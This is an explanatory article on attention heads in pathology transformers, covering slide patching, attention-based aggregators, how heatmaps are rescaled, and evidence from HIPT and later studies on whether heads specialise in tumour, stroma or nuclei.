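# Attention heads in pathology transformers: what they focus on and what attention maps can show

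## How a transformer reads a tissue slide

An attention head is a small computation inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. The head receives a list of vectors, gives each one a weight between 0 and 1, and outputs their weighted average. When the vectors represent places in an image, researchers can make an attention map by colouring each place according to its weight. Researchers who apply transformers to images of human tissue do this routinely, and some of their maps seem to show one head giving high weights to the tumour and another to the connective tissue around it. Interpreting these maps requires some knowledge of how the tissue image is converted into vectors and how the weights are converted into colours.

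### The slide and its patches

To make a slide, a laboratory cuts a very thin slice of tissue, lays it on glass and stains it, because unstained tissue is almost transparent. The standard stain combines two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell and the protein fibres between cells pink. The tumour is the mass of cancer cells, which often crowd together and have large, dark nuclei. The stroma is the connective tissue around and between the cancer cells. It is mostly pink fibres, with blood vessels, the cells that make the fibres and often immune cells.

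A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification. In *Efficient deep neural networks for cancer detection on histopathology*, Socolovsky, López and colleagues (2025) used bowel-cancer slides scanned at 0.25 micrometres per pixel. Each slide image was about a billion pixels and 1.5 gigabytes. Ordinary networks can't process an image that large at once, so software cuts it into patches, typically 256 by 256 pixels. At this resolution, a patch is 64 micrometres wide and holds a few dozen cells at most.

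*Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes CLAM, a widely used pipeline whose code was published with it. CLAM shrinks the slide, keeps the regions whose colour is saturated enough to be tissue, fills small holes in the outline, and crops patches from everything inside it. A needle biopsy yields hundreds of patches, and a large surgical specimen can yield hundreds of thousands.

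The diagnosis applies to the whole slide, and usually nobody has marked which patches contain tumour. Models are therefore trained with multiple instance learning (MIL), which treats each slide as a bag of patches with one label. In the classical version, a bag is positive if at least one of its patches is positive. This is a bigger problem for some diseases than others. *TransMIL* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2021) reports that cancer covers on average less than 10% of the tissue on positive slides in CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients, but more than 80% in a public set of lung-cancer slides. Most patches on a positive lymph-node slide are therefore healthy.

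### Two stages, two kinds of attention map

Most slide models work in two stages. A patch encoder turns each patch into a vector of, say, 1,024 numbers. A slide aggregator then combines the vectors of all patches into one slide vector, from which a small classifier computes the prediction. Researchers now often freeze the encoder (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024, *xMIL*), which means they take one already trained on a large image collection and train only the later parts on their own slides.

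Either stage may contain attention, and "attention map" means something different in each. Lu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both used an older convolutional network as the encoder. It has no attention heads, so every attention map in their papers comes from the aggregator. Many newer encoders are vision transformers, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A vision transformer cuts each patch of the slide into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector called a token. At that size, a patch of 256 by 256 pixels gives 256 squares. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues call these squares "patches", whereas pathologists use the word for the larger image.) The model adds to each token a learned vector that encodes its position, and puts one extra token in front, the class token, which corresponds to no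 place in the image. The class token gathers information from the others, and its final state serves as the vector for the whole patch.

An attention map from the patch encoder has one weight for each small square within a patch. At a quarter of a micrometre per pixel, each square is 4 micrometres wide, which is smaller than most cells, so the map can in principle separate a nucleus from the fibre next to it. A map from the slide aggregator has only one weight per patch, so the whole patch gets one colour even if it contains both tumour and stroma.

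When the encoder is frozen, its heads compute the same weights for a given patch whether the aggregator predicts survival or cancer subtype. A head map from a frozen encoder therefore shows, at most, what information the encoder makes available to the aggregator, and nothing specific to the slide-level task.

### Inside one attention head

The computation comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer for machine translation. Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. A head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors for every token:

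$$Q = XW^Q, \qquad K = XW^K, \qquad V = XW^V$$

The rows of $Q$ are queries, those of $K$ are keys, and those of $V$ are values. The query of one token, multiplied number by number with the key of another and summed, gives a score for how well the two match. The values are what the head actually passes on. The whole head is then

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head} = AV$$

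where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that every row of $A$ consists of positive numbers that sum to 1. These are the attention weights. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is a matter of numerical hygiene: long vectors tend to produce large scores, and large scores push softmax towards giving one token nearly everything, a state in which training hardly moves.

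We can work through a head by hand with three tokens: the class token, a square that shows tumour and a square that shows stroma. In this example, the class token's query is $(2, 0, 1, 0)$, which has four numbers, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. Each value vector has two numbers.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | $e$ to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
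| Tumour square | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| Stroma square | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 4) |

The head's output for the class token is the weighted sum of the last column, about $(0.67, 0.98)$. An attention map shows the weights but not the values, so this would look like a tumour head, with two thirds of its weight on the tumour square. However, the larger number in the output came from the stroma, which got only a quarter of the weight but had a bigger value vector.

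The example covers one row of $A$. A head computes a row for every token, so with 256 squares and a class token, the matrix has 257 rows and 257 columns. Published head maps usually show only the class token's row, rearranged into the patch's 16-by-16 grid.

A transformer layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, then joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, the output projection $W^O$:

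$$\text{MultiHead}(X) = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \dots, \text{head}_h)\,W^O = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \text{head}_i\,W^O_i$$

Here $W^O_i$ is the block of rows in $W^O$ that corresponds to head $i$. The second form follows from the first by matrix algebra and shows the mixing as a sum with one term per head. If the block for the head in the table were all zeros, that head would contribute nothing to the rest of the network, but its attention map would be unchanged.

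The layer adds this sum to its input vectors, so information can also bypass the heads unchanged. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each with keys of length 64. The smallest vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in total), and the next size up has 24 layers of 16 (384 in total). Anyone who prints the attention map of one head from these models has therefore chosen it from 144 or 384.

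Attention heads come to differ during training because each has its own matrices; the formula itself doesn't give any head a particular role. Vaswani and colleagues observed that their heads had clearly learned different tasks, some apparently related to grammar. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured one such difference: how far from the query token a head's attention weight falls on average. In the lowest layers, some heads spread their weight over most of the image, while others consistently kept it close to the query token. This distance doesn't show whether heads separate tissue types. The evidence for that claim comes from later visualizations of encoders trained on pathology images without labels.

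### From patch vectors to a slide vector

The simplest aggregator takes the plain average of all patch vectors. On slides with little tumour this works badly, since thousands of healthy patches drown out the few that matter. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one whose weights the model learns:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_k^\top)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j^\top)\}}$$

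Here $h_k$ is the vector of patch $k$, $K$ is the number of patches, and $z$ is the slide vector. The vector $w$ and the matrix $V$ are learned (this $V$ is unrelated to the values above). A small network gives each patch a raw score, softmax turns the scores into weights $a_k$ that sum to 1, and $z$ is the weighted average of the patch vectors.

This attention is simpler than the transformer's. A patch's raw score depends only on that patch, with no queries and no comparison between patches. Other patches affect its final weight only through the denominator. There is also just one set of weights, so it is in effect a single head. Lu and colleagues kept the scheme but gave CLAM a separate set of weights for each diagnosis, so a model for three kidney-cancer subtypes computes three slide vectors, each with its own map.

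TransMIL, from Shao and colleagues, instead treats the patch vectors as tokens of a transformer. Two layers of self-attention compare the patches with one another, and a module between the layers encodes where the patches lie on the slide. A class token provides the slide vector. A CAMELYON16 slide has about 8,800 patches, so a full comparison would need some 77 million weights per head. The model therefore approximates the comparison using a small set of representative tokens.

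Shao and colleagues compared the three aggregators by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random positive slide above a random negative one. On CAMELYON16, plain averaging scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance, while attention pooling scored 0.88 and TransMIL 0.93. On the lung slides, where tumour is nearly everywhere, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.96 respectively. Weighting the patches clearly helps a model that has to find a small tumour, but these scores don't show that a map of the weights explains why a given slide got its label.

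### How weights become a heatmap

On a slide of 8,800 patches, the average weight is about 0.0001. Raw weights would give a nearly black picture, so everyone rescales them, and the choice of scale strongly affects the result. Ilse and colleagues subtracted the smallest weight in the image and divided by the range, so the lowest patch gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Lu and colleagues used percentiles. They ranked the raw scores from before the softmax within the slide and spread the ranks between 0 and 1. Suppose a slide has only five patches, and one of them has most of the weight.

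| Raw score | Attention weight | Rescaled by range | Rescaled by percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Scaling attention weights by their range shows one bright patch on a dark slide. Converting them to percentiles shows a smooth gradient from hot to cold, with the second patch at 0.75 although its weight is under 2%. Percentiles prevent a single extreme patch from making all the others look dark, but they preserve only the order of the patches.

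Both methods rescale within each slide, so every slide has a hottest patch, even a slide with no tumour. The same red on two slides may stand for very different weights. Lu and colleagues warn that the scores are relative and that readers should not expect the maps to outline the tumour exactly.

To draw the map, Lu and colleagues convert the numbers to colours from blue (low) to red (high), put each colour at its patch's position, and lay the result half-transparent over the slide. One colour per patch looks blocky, so for a finer picture they cut the region again into patches that overlap by 95%, score them all, and average the scores where patches overlap. This is valid with attention pooling because a patch's raw score depends only on that patch, though most of the patches behind the finer picture were never part of the prediction. It is harder to justify with TransMIL, where adding patches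 changes the attention of all the others. Maps from a patch encoder have a similar problem on a smaller scale: the 16-by-16 grid has to be enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, and smoothing between grid points gives the coloured areas crisp, natural-looking borders that the model never computed.

### Three questions about one picture

People usually judge a heatmap by whether its red areas fall where a pathologist would look. Shao and colleagues found that a heatmap of a kidney-cancer slide agreed closely with an expert's outline of the tumour, and took this as a sign of "great interpretability". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language models, distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either without being the other. The paper gives the example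 of a text generator that has learned from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. Its sentences may well persuade people, but nothing ties them to what that model computed. Agreement with an expert's outline is evidence that a heatmap is plausible, but it does not settle whether the heatmap is faithful, since a model could weight the tumour heavily and still base its answer on something else.

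It helps to split the matter into three questions, which need different evidence.

The attention weights show where a head attends in any single image. To find out whether a head attends mostly to the same kind of tissue across many images (head specialisation), someone has to label the tissue and count how often the head attends to each kind.

The attention weights alone can't show whether the model uses what the head passes on, because that also depends on the values, the head's block of the output projection, and everything the later layers do. To find out, one has to interfere with the head and see how the model's output changes.

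A heatmap can highlight tissue that doesn't drive the prediction. In CLAM the classifier is linear, so its score for a diagnosis is, apart from a constant, the sum of $a_k\,(c \cdot h_k)$ over all patches, where $a_k$ is the patch's attention weight, $h_k$ is its feature vector, and $c$ is the classifier's weight vector for that diagnosis. The heatmap shows only $a_k$. The other factor, $c \cdot h_k$, can be zero or negative, so a bright red patch may add nothing to the score or even lower it. A transformer's score has no such simple breakdown, so its attention map alone is even weaker evidence of what drove the prediction.

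Published work often treats these questions as one. Socolovsky and colleagues write that highlighting the heavily weighted tiles gave them "direct insight into the criteria that the AI was following", whereas Hense and colleagues consider attention's faithfulness limited, and a separate literature debates the issue. Pathologists sometimes draw on the glass, and in the Socolovsky training collection, pen marks appeared on 35% of the tumour slides and 26% of the normal ones, so a model might learn to detect ink. Socolovsky and colleagues argue that an attention map would expose this by highlighting the pen marks. It might, and that would be a useful warning, but finding out whether the diagnosis depends on the ink requires removing it and running the model again.

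## HIPT: heads that appear to separate cells, stroma and empty space

Much of the discussion of tumour heads and stroma heads in pathology goes back to two 2022 papers with the same first author. One of them, the workshop paper *Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn Visual Concepts in Histopathology* (Chen and Krishnan, 2022), compared three patch encoders. The first was the usual choice at the time, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other two were a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained without labels on about two million patches of breast-cancer tissue. The transformer was trained with a method called DINO.

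The three performed similarly as encoders on a task that separates two subtypes of breast cancer, with AUCs of 0.884, 0.879 and 0.886. A network with no attention heads therefore did about as well as the transformer when data were plentiful. The transformer did better only when the slide-level model had half of the training slides or fewer. With a quarter of them, its AUC was 0.809, against 0.756 and 0.774 for the other two.

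Chen and Krishnan's better-known finding came from colouring the transformer's attention one head at a time. One head seemed to mark cells, another stroma, and another fat and air pockets, although the model was trained without labels for any of these. For the cell head, they coloured every square with an attention weight above 0.5 red. Raw weights in a patch sum to 1, so at most one square could exceed 0.5, but the pictures mark many. They must have rescaled the weights first, so red means high only relative to the rest of the same patch.

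### One transformer on top of another

The second paper, *Scaling Vision Transformers to Gigapixel Images via Hierarchical Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022), repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. It introduced the Hierarchical Image Pyramid Transformer (HIPT), which was trained on 10,678 slides of 33 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection.

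HIPT processes a slide with three transformers in sequence. The first, a patch encoder, takes a patch of 256 by 256 pixels, compares the 256 squares of 16 by 16 pixels inside it, and returns one class token for the patch. At half a micrometre per pixel, each square is 8 micrometres wide, roughly the size of a cell. The second transformer takes a region of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, about 2 millimetres wide, and compares the class tokens of its 256 patches. The third, which is very small, combines the regions into a slide vector. Chen and colleagues trained the first two without labels and then froze them. Only the third was trained on slide labels, so the head maps of the first two don't depend on the prediction task.

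A pathologist looked at the maps across several cancer types, and Chen and colleagues report the following division of labour.

| Transformer | Heads | Tissue with high attention |
|---|---|---|
| Patch level | 1 and 2 | Stroma, red blood cells |
| Patch level | 3 and 4 | Cells: normal, abnormal and immune |
| Patch level | 5 and 6 | White space: fat, air pockets, the hollow centres of glands |
| Region level | 1 to 3 | The border between tumour and stroma |
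| Region level | 4 to 6 | Nests of tumour cells and other areas dense with tumour |

The region-level maps show features too large to fit inside one patch. In bowel cancer, for instance, some heads gave high weights to places where the tumour was growing into stroma and muscle, and others to badly formed glands. Chen and colleagues also overlaid the region-level and patch-level maps. If a region-level head gives high weights to the tumour border and a patch-level head gives high weights to cells, the combined map shows cells near the border. This separates tumour cells scattered in stroma from tumour cells packed together, which neither map could do alone.

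All the maps come from the last layer of each transformer. The patch-level transformer has eight layers of six heads, according to the paper, so the table describes only 6 of its 48 heads. The number of region-level heads is unclear because the paper lists three per layer in its methods section and six in its results. According to the supplement, the pathologist found that two or three heads in each transformer picked out distinct tissue, which is a weaker claim than that every head has a role.

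### What DINO rewards

DINO is short for "self-distillation with no labels", a method that Mathilde Caron and colleagues published in 2021. It trains two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher. For each patch, HIPT's version cuts out two large crops, 224 pixels wide, and eight small ones, 96 pixels wide. It flips some of them and shifts their colours. The teacher processes the large crops and the student the small ones. Each network ends in a list of probabilities over categories that have no assigned meaning, and training adjusts the student to minimise

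$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{8} H\big(p_t(g_i),\, p_s(l_j)\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \log q_c$$

where $g_i$ is a large crop, $l_j$ a small one, $p_t$ the teacher's probabilities and $p_s$ the student's. The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the student puts its probability where the teacher does. So the student has to guess, from a small piece of tissue, what the teacher makes of nearly the whole patch, and it does this for 16 pairs of crops. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. (DINO also normalises the teacher's output, because otherwise both networks could give the same answer for every image and match perfectly.)

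Chen and colleagues trained the patch-level transformer for 400,000 steps of 256 patches each, or about one pass through its 104 million patches. They then used the same method to train the region-level transformer. They treated each region as a 16-by-16 grid of patch vectors and took small crops of 6 by 6 patches and large crops of 14 by 14 from the grid.

The formula scores only the final output and has no term for tissue types, heads or attention weights. If heads end up attending to different tissue, that is a by-product that needs explaining.

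### How heads could come to differ

Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Separate projections allow heads to differ, but whether they do depends on how training changes them. In the notation of the previous section, a layer's heads together add $Y = \sum_i A_i X W^V_i W^O_i$ to its input, where $A_i$ holds the attention weights of head $i$. Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $Y$, which says how the loss would change if $Y$ changed. Then the gradient for one head's value matrix is

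$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^V_i} = X^\top A_i^\top\, G\, (W^O_i)^\top$$

$X$ and $G$ are the same for every head in the layer, and the other terms are specific to head $i$. If two heads started with identical matrices, they would get identical updates at every step and stay identical (the gradients for queries and keys behave the same way). Random starting values prevent this because heads that differ slightly at the start get different updates, and the differences can grow.

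That much is certain, but it shows only that heads won't be identical, not why they would divide along the lines a pathologist would draw. They might do so because all heads share the same $G$. Once one head supplies information about nuclei, a second nucleus head could fix less of the remaining error, so the second head reduces the error more by supplying something else. This is conjecture, and the HIPT table fits it only partly, because the patch-level heads come in pairs that mark the same tissue.

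Chance may determine which head marks what. Chen and colleagues trained one version of the patch encoder on all cancers and another on breast cancer only. The head that best marked cells was head 0 in the breast-only version and head 3 in the other. Chance could explain the difference, but so could the training data. Training the same model on the same data from several random starts would test whether chance alone can change which head marks cells.

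Chen and Krishnan also conjecture that DINO's objective suits tissue unusually well because of its use of crops. A small crop of a slide contains whole cells and the material around them, which are very informative about the rest of the patch, while a small crop of a photograph may contain only colour and texture. On this view, the student learns to recognise cells and stroma because they help it predict the teacher's output. The idea is reasonable, but their comparison can't confirm it because their other label-free method, SimCLR, used a convolutional network. The objective and the architecture therefore changed together, and only the transformer had attention heads to examine.

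Colour matching could also explain all of the patch-level maps, since nuclei, stroma and empty space differ sharply in colour on an H&E slide (purple, pink and white). Red blood cells, which eosin stains strongly pink, appeared in the same heads as stroma, which suggests that colour plays a role. DINO's colour shifts discourage the model from relying on exact shades, but they change a whole crop at once and mostly leave pink and purple distinguishable within it. Recolouring the patches and recomputing the maps would show how much of the pattern depends on colour. The region-level maps are harder to explain by colour, since a border between tumour and stroma has no colour of its own.

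### Two later tests on photographs

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this account, though both use photographs of everyday scenes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, asked whether specialisation depends on how far a head can attend. They trained two 32-layer image encoders on the same data from random starting values, each attached to a small language model. In one encoder, every token could attend to the whole image, while in the other, 28 of the layers confined each token to a fixed window of 64 tokens.

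They then used photographs with known object outlines and added up the attention that each square received from all the others. For each head and image, they computed the chance that a random object square received more attention than a random background square. A value near 1 means that the head consistently gives more attention to objects than to background, and a value near 0 means the reverse. Both count as specialisation, so they subtracted values below 0.5 from 1, turning 0.3 into 0.7, and averaged the results over images, layers and heads.

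The encoder with full attention scored 0.606 and the windowed one 0.577. This gap is small and comes from a single training run of each, but it recurs in published models. Among 16 of them, the 11 with full attention scored between 0.610 and 0.648, and the 5 with windows scored between 0.584 and 0.586. The five windowed models are not independent cases, because four contain the same Qwen2.5-VL encoder design, paired with language models of different sizes, and the fifth has the same dimensions. When He and colleagues replaced the fixed windows with overlapping ones, the score rose to 0.588, and to 0.600 when they also ordered the tokens so that neighbours in the sequence were neighbours in the image. Heads therefore seem to separate objects from background better when they can compare distant parts of an image.

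The absolute scores can overstate specialisation because the folding happens separately for each image. A head with no preference will score slightly above 0.5 by chance. A head that favoured objects in one photograph and background in the next would also look specialised, although He and colleagues report that individual heads kept the same preference across their images.

Their results suggest that the separation doesn't depend on DINO specifically. DINOv2 and DINOv3, two successors of DINO, scored 0.626 and 0.642, well inside the range of full-attention encoders trained on images with text. The separation also appears early in training. In the full-attention encoder, the score was 0.627 at step 2,000, the first measurement, and gradually fell to 0.604 by step 10,000. Some of the separation might exist before training, since objects often differ from their background in brightness and colour.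 A score for the untrained network would settle that.

Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, started from DINOv2 and argued that its heads overlap too much, though they acknowledged that the unmodified model's heads already respond to different content within an image. Averaged over a large set of photographs, most heads in the last layer concentrated on the centre of the image. In one example, a picture of doughnuts in front of a box, all 16 heads gave at least some weight to the box.

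Their remedy adds two terms to the training objective. The first term selects the 5 heads with the most attention inside a random box in each image, scales up their output, and sets the other 11 to zero. It then trains the student to match the teacher's output for the contents of the box alone. For the second term, the teacher receives the image with the box masked out, and the student uses only the heads that attend most outside the box. Heads that attend to an area therefore have to encode the information about it.

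As intended, individual heads focused more narrowly but together still covered the image. Nozawa and colleagues measured how evenly each head spreads its attention, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. The average fell from 0.88 to 0.75, while the figure for all heads combined barely changed (0.93 to 0.92). In a simple segmentation based on the averaged attention, the overlap between predicted and true outlines also rose from 63.7% to 67.3%.

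DINO's ordinary self-distillation objective seems to allow a good deal of redundancy between heads, since the extra terms would otherwise have added little. That would fit the paired heads in HIPT. However, the new specialisation is mostly by position, which means little in a tissue patch because a patch has no natural centre or correct orientation. The experiment shows that a training objective can make heads differ, but it does not show what makes them focus on particular tissue.

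Nozawa and colleagues also provide the best argument for giving DINO some credit. They applied the same simple segmentation to published models and found that attention followed objects most closely in the self-distilled model, DINOv2, with an overlap of 52%, compared with 47% for a model trained on captions and 38% for one trained on labels. The models had different training data, so the objective may not fully explain the difference. The result is compatible with the scores from He and colleagues, because an average over all heads can follow objects well or badly without the heads differing much in how specialised they are.

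More specialisation did not reliably mean a better model in either study. The extra terms Nozawa and colleagues added lowered image classification accuracy from 81.7% to 80.3% on one measure. In the other study, the design with the highest specialisation score (0.611) did worse on image tasks than plain full attention. When He and colleagues disabled heads in that study, the most specialised were no more important than the least specialised.

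### What the HIPT pictures leave open

The HIPT figures show a small number of patches and regions, and Chen and colleagues don't say how they chose them. Six heads at each level give 36 combined maps for every region, so there are many to choose from when looking for one that is easy to interpret. A pathologist judged the maps by eye, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often each head highlighted the tissue listed for it in the table. One figure shows the attention maps of the two patch encoders beside the output of a program that outlines cells. Chen and colleagues conclude that the encoder for all cancers marks tumour and immune cells better, while the breast-only one sometimes highlights blood cells instead. They could have counted how often the maps matched the outlines, but they reported only their visual impression.

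They also take HIPT's accuracy as support for the maps. HIPT did distinguish cancer subtypes better than its rivals, for example with an AUC of 0.952 on lung cancer against 0.928 for CLAM. But these rivals all used patch vectors from the same patch-level transformer as HIPT. Every model therefore included the cell, stroma and white-space heads, so those heads can't explain why HIPT did better.

The region-level transformer might contribute to the model's predictions. When Chen and colleagues replaced the transformers above the patch level with simple attention pooling, the AUC fell to 0.928 on lung cancer, and from 0.874 to 0.837 on breast cancer. This is the closest the paper comes to an intervention, but it removes whole transformers at once, so it can't show whether the heads that attend to the tumour border contributed more than those that attend to the tumour nests, or whether the model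 used either in the way their maps suggest.

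## Head maps compared with tissue segmentation and gene activity

Chen and colleagues judged HIPT's head maps only by eye. In *From Modern CNNs to Vision Transformers* (2022), Springenberg, Frommholz and colleagues measured how much attention each head in two vision transformers gives to different parts of the image, partly to quantify the earlier claims about how heads specialise.

### Two transformers and three masks

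Springenberg and colleagues analysed heads using PCam, a public set of 327,680 small lymph-node images from breast-cancer patients, each labelled for whether it contains tumour that has spread to the node. The larger transformer, ViT-L, has 303 million parameters and 16 heads in its last layer, and the smaller one, ViT-T, has 5.5 million and 3. Both had already been trained to classify ordinary photographs, and the researchers then trained every layer further on PCam. The heads in these models could therefore adapt to finding tumour, unlike those in HIPT, whose encoders were trained without diagnoses.

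For each test image with tumour, Springenberg and colleagues made three masks. A separate network outlined the cell nuclei, a brightness threshold picked out the empty background, and everything else counted as "tissue". They then took the class token's attention weights from each head in the last layer, which form a 14 by 14 grid, and enlarged each grid to 224 by 224 pixels to compare it with the masks.

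Their first measure is the share of a head's attention that falls inside a mask. If $a_i$ is the attention at pixel $i$, the share is

$$M = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{mask}} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The share of a head's attention that falls on a mask means little without a baseline, because a map unrelated to the tissue would still put weight on each mask in proportion to its area. Springenberg and colleagues give random values of 0.47 for nuclei, 0.42 for tissue and 0.11 for background, so a head with half its attention on nuclei is barely above chance.

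The other measure is the correlation $r$ between the attention at each pixel and the mask value, which is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for random maps.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose an image has 100 squares, half of them nuclei. One head gives every nuclei square a weight of 0.012 and every other square 0.008. Another gives 0.6 to a single nuclei square, 0.4 to a single square elsewhere, and nothing to the rest. Both have 60% of their attention on nuclei, but the correlation is 1 for the head that spreads its attention and only about 0.03 for the head that concentrates it. Within one image, the measures are related by

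$$r = \frac{M - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \cdot \frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $p$ is the mask's share of the area, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the attention. When a head concentrates on a few places, $\sigma$ is large compared with $\mu$, and the correlation is low even if the share is high.

### How strong the preferences are

The table lists the ViT-L head with the highest correlation for each mask, the strongest nuclei head in ViT-T, and ViT-L's head 4, which has a larger share of its attention on nuclei than any other head.

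| Head | Mask | Share of attention | Share at random | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L head 7 | Nuclei | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.083 |
| ViT-L head 8 | Tissue | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.106 |
| ViT-L head 10 | Background | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.112 |
| ViT-T head 3 | Nuclei | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.223 |
| ViT-L head 4 | Nuclei | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.026 |

These preferences are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the fraction of variation that two quantities share, so the nuclei mask accounts for about 5% of the variation in ViT-T head 3's attention. For the best ViT-L heads, the figure is about 1%.

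Only four of ViT-L's 16 heads (1, 4, 10 and 15) are above chance on both nuclei and background and far below it on tissue. Springenberg and colleagues write that the heads seem to focus mostly on nuclei and background rather than on tissue, but the other 12 are all close to random, with shares of 0.44 to 0.50 on nuclei, 0.42 to 0.48 on tissue and 0.07 to 0.09 on background. (The paper prints a background share of 0.9 for head 5, which must be a misprint for 0.09 because the head's other two shares add up to 0.91.) Averaged over all 16 heads, the share on nuclei is 0.495, only slightly above the baseline.

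The correlation of 0.223 may be low partly because of how it was measured. One square of the 14-by-14 grid can contain both a nucleus and its surroundings, so even an ideal nuclei head couldn't reach a correlation of 1, and mistakes in the nuclei mask lower the figure further. Still, nuclei are the darkest things on most slides, so a simple map of darkness would probably correlate with the mask much more strongly. That map would be a useful benchmark for any head that researchers want to call a nuclei head.

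The paper also gives p-values of about 0.01 to 0.02 for most of the correlations with nuclei. These p-values probably overstate the evidence. Enlarging the grid turns 196 weights into 50,176 pixels, and neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so they aren't independent observations.

During training, Springenberg and colleagues randomly shifted the hue of the images across the whole spectrum, which bears on the suspicion that head maps only reflect colour. A nucleus could be green in one image and orange in the next, so ViT-T's head 3 can't depend on purple specifically, though it could still depend on darkness.

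### Why there is no tumour head in these results

Springenberg and colleagues note that the nuclei mask can't distinguish healthy nuclei from cancerous ones. Lymph nodes are full of healthy immune cells with dark nuclei, so a head that attends mostly to nuclei might be attending to tumour cells, immune cells or both. The "tissue" mask similarly combines stroma with the parts of tumour cells outside the nucleus. Even a perfect score on these masks would not show that a head attends specifically to tumour or stroma.

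The results also come from one trained model of each size. Springenberg and colleagues trained each architecture five times but analysed the heads from only one run because head maps can differ between runs. Comparing all five could have helped show whether training regularly produces exactly one ViT-T head with a correlation near 0.2 for nuclei, or whether that head arose by chance.

Overlap scores are useful for refuting claims about where a head attends. For example, a share of 0.50 against 0.47 is a reason to stop calling head 7 a nuclei head. Consistently high scores over many images could also establish that a head specialises, provided the masks separate the right tissues. But the scores, like the maps, can't show whether later layers use the head's output. They also don't identify the feature that attracts the attention, because anything that usually occurs in the same place as nuclei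 would produce the same overlap.

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that attention maps are not directly connected to the diagnosis. They assume that a large attention weight resembles evidence for cancer so that they can compare these maps with those from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the prediction back to the pixels.

Fluorescence microscopy provides better masks because different dyes mark different parts of the cell, so the image itself shows where each structure is. *Unbiased single-cell morphology with self-supervised vision transformers* compares head maps with stained structures in 50 randomly chosen cells, using intersection over union, which is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Some of the 12 last-layer heads matched one dye, while others covered several structures about equally. This measure also needs a baseline, because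 if a map and a structure are unrelated and each covers half of the image, the expected score is about a third, not zero.

*The Next Layer* (2025) used 300 ordinary lung-cancer slides on which pathologists had marked seven kinds of region, including tumour and stroma. It measured how slide-level attention divides between these regions. Scoring each head of a patch encoder against such annotations would directly test whether any heads focus on tumour or on stroma.

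### Background heads and artefact tokens

Three ViT-L heads put far more attention on empty background than expected by chance (0.18 for head 4, and 0.21 for heads 10 and 15). Background has no diagnostic value in itself, but the shape of an empty space can help identify a gland or vessel. The heads may also attend to background for reasons unrelated to pathology.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described isolated bright spots in the attention maps of many vision transformers, often in uninteresting parts of a photograph. The tokens at these spots, called high-norm tokens, had vectors about ten times as long as normal and made up about 2% of all tokens. They appeared mostly where an image patch looked almost the same as its neighbours.

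To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on one token at a time. Models that predicted a token's position in the image were right 42% of the time for normal tokens and 23% for high-norm ones. Models that identified the type of aircraft in the image were right 17% of the time for normal tokens and 79% for high-norm ones. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large transformers learn to recognise squares with redundant content, discard that content, and use the tokens to store information about the whole image.

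If that is right, a head that attends to such a token may be retrieving information about the whole image, even though the attention map shows a bright spot on a patch of empty glass. The spot would then not mark anything in the tissue that a pathologist could interpret.

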